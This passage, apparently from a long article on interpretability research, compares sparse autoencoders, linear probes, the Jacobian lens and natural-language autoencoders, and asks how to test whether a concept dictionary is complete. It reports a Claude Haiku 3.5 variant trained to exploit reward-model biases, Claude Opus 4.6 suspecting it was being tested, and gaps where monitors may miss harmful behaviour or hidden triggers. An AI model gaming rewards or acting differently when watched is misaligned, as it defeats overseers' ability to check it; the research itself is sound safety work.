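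To see whether the SAE had lost relevant information, the team also trained linear probes on its reconstructions. The score dropped by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. So the reconstruction leaves out something about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would barely have revealed it. This doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks a feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues point out two other possibilities: the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. They also doubt whether a model has a set of "true concepts" at all.

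The SAE did help expose flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks; only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions on a much wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and made some of them harder with scarce data or wrong labels. SAEs did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that apparent advantages for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough simple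 method to compare them with.

Peng and colleagues reply that these are all tests on known concepts, where SAEs start at a disadvantage because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. This is a fair explanation of the probing results, but SAEs' strengths and weaknesses don't divide neatly between discovering concepts and using known ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used other methods to match SAEs at finding accidental patterns in datasets, which is a kind of discovery. Peng and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which SAEs did well with known concepts, such as steering a model's output with carefully chosen latents.

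Researchers still use SAEs for exploration. In June 2026, Anthropic described how its researchers look through the latents active in transcripts of worrying behaviour. Even a short transcript can have thousands of active latents, many about syntax or particular words. A team there averaged the activations over whole turns of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. When a chatbot wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

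A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They were less useful for identifying the right turn among ten, with a success rate of 74 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary latents. Averaging shortens the description by losing detail. For example, something that happens on only one token of a 500-token turn has a weight of just 1/500 in the average.

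A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has labelled, and it may pick up information that the network contains but never uses. If a probe fails to find a concept, the network may still represent it in a form that a single direction can't capture.

### Looking up a word in the activations

More recent methods let researchers look for a concept by name, without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would, on average, change the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones:

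J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is a table of numbers, calculated once for each layer from about a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation inclines the model to produce it at some point. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "soccer" scored highly just before the model named it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

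The lens shows what a model is ready to put into words, a small part of what it represents. Combinations of a few of the lens's directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. That small part can still have a large effect on the model's answers. In similar swaps, Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for each concept in two. Swapping the part that the lens could express, about 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance, put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the much larger remainder.

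The researchers don't think the lens is enough to monitor a model. A well-learned harmful behaviour might run automatically, without involving anything the model is ready to output. Like an SAE, the lens also has a fixed vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that uses hidden instructions to hijack a model, has no token of its own, so the lens can show it only as two separate words.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extended the method to phrases. Its Concept Lens takes high-scoring tokens such as "black" and has the model complete them into candidates such as "black hole". For each candidate, it runs the model on an unrelated sentence with an instruction to keep the phrase in mind, and computes a direction for the phrase from the resulting activations. Finally, it ranks the phrases and single tokens together by how well they match the original activation.

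They tested this on 2,400 incomplete sentences that required an unstated intermediate idea. For example, a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light ends with "event horizon", and the unstated idea is a black hole. Across five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 37 per cent of cases when the method started from the Jacobian lens and 55 per cent when it started from another lens. A method that searched a list of phrases drawn up in advance had a rate of 22 per cent.

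Most of the failures came from the choice of candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidate list, it ranked in the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the lens. When the method had to find the phrase itself, this fell to 23 to 62 per cent. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, too many to try. The method can therefore test for almost any concept that someone names, but it can easily miss concepts when it has to generate the candidates.

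Even for a named concept, a ranking shows only relative strength. Some phrase always ranks first, and a concept that is present can drop out of the top ten because others are stronger. To conclude that a concept is absent, researchers would need a cut-off score and a measured error rate at that cut-off.

### Describing activations in sentences

A language model can also describe an activation without any list of candidates. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the other approximately reconstructs the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. The pair works like an SAE with English text in place of the sparse code.

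The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before anything in the conversation seemed to suggest it, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. It is hard to think of a question they could have asked that would have led them to these examples.

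In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, this version added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Agents with access to the descriptions could work out the reason for such habits without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help agents do this. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the agents found none for reward-model bias in general.

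The comparison somewhat favours the descriptions, because the model that wrote them started as a copy of the one under investigation and so already contained information about the biases. Neither method's training texts mentioned the biases. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions of a later layer named particular biases but never mentioned reward models.

The descriptions can be wrong as well as incomplete. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. The researchers also worry that the model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the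 trigger for a hidden behaviour.

When a description doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence of its absence. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The team checked descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response, and the suspicion appeared in them less often than in the model's own words, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention the suspicion.

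English can express far more concepts than any dictionary of latents contains, so these methods largely remove the limit on what researchers can name. But a description of a few hundred words still has to leave most things out, and what it includes depends on how the describing model was trained. Researchers also have to choose which layer to describe and, in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which tokens, because describing every token becomes impractical.

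Asking direct questions about an activation makes the choice more obvious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer such questions, and simple rewordings changed the models' scores by up to 10 percentage points. A question can also suggest its own answer, so a model asked whether the user is Russian may guess from the question instead of reading the activation. A dictionary has an advantage here because its entries are the same for every input and researchers can test them one by one.

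### Claims with stated limits

We can test a claim that a dictionary is complete once the claim specifies which concepts are covered, in which texts, and down to what frequency. For instance, someone might claim that a dictionary covers each of 1,000 listed concepts that occur at least once in a million texts from a particular source. To count as covered, a concept would need a latent that fires on at least 90 per cent of the texts containing it and hardly ever on others. Without the second condition, a latent that fired on every text would pass.

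For a single concept, 29 texts are enough if the latent fires on all of them. A latent that fired less than 90 per cent of the time would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. To be equally confident about all 1,000 concepts at once, the auditor needs about 94 texts for each, and the latent must again fire on all of them. The test texts must be different from those used to choose the latent.

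The frequency limit exists because examples of rare concepts are hard to find. If a concept occurs in one of every million texts, the auditor will have to search about 94 million texts to collect 94 examples. A language model could write the examples instead, as in the sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, but then the claim would hold only for texts written by that model.

Auditors can use a much longer list of concepts if they test only a random sample of it. Suppose a medical catalogue has 50,000 entries, and an auditor tests 400 at random and finds a good latent for 360. The dictionary then probably covers between 87 and 93 per cent of the catalogue. This estimate doesn't apply to concepts that no catalogue contains, such as those that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

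The source of the texts matters just as much, as the DeepMind experiment with new jailbreaks showed. Elhage and colleagues wanted claims that would hold for every input to the model, including kinds absent from its training data.

When a dictionary's coverage of a concept has been tested, a latent's failure to fire can be evidence that the concept is absent, within the limits of the test. Suppose a latent fires in 90 per cent of transcripts that contain a certain kind of deception and in 1 per cent of the rest. If it does not fire on a new transcript from the same source, the odds that the transcript contains that kind of deception fall to about a tenth of what they were.

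Researchers can also test whether the missing features matter for a particular behaviour without knowing what those features are. They can run the model on the SAE's reconstructions, as Gao and colleagues did, and see whether it still refuses the same dangerous requests. If it does, those refusals don't depend on anything the dictionary leaves out at that layer. Researchers can then switch off the latents one at a time to find which ones the refusals depend on. This comes close to what Elhage and colleagues wanted to say about circuits, but only for the requests tested, and only if the latents' names are accurate. A latent labelled "politeness", for example, could also contain part of a feature for deception.
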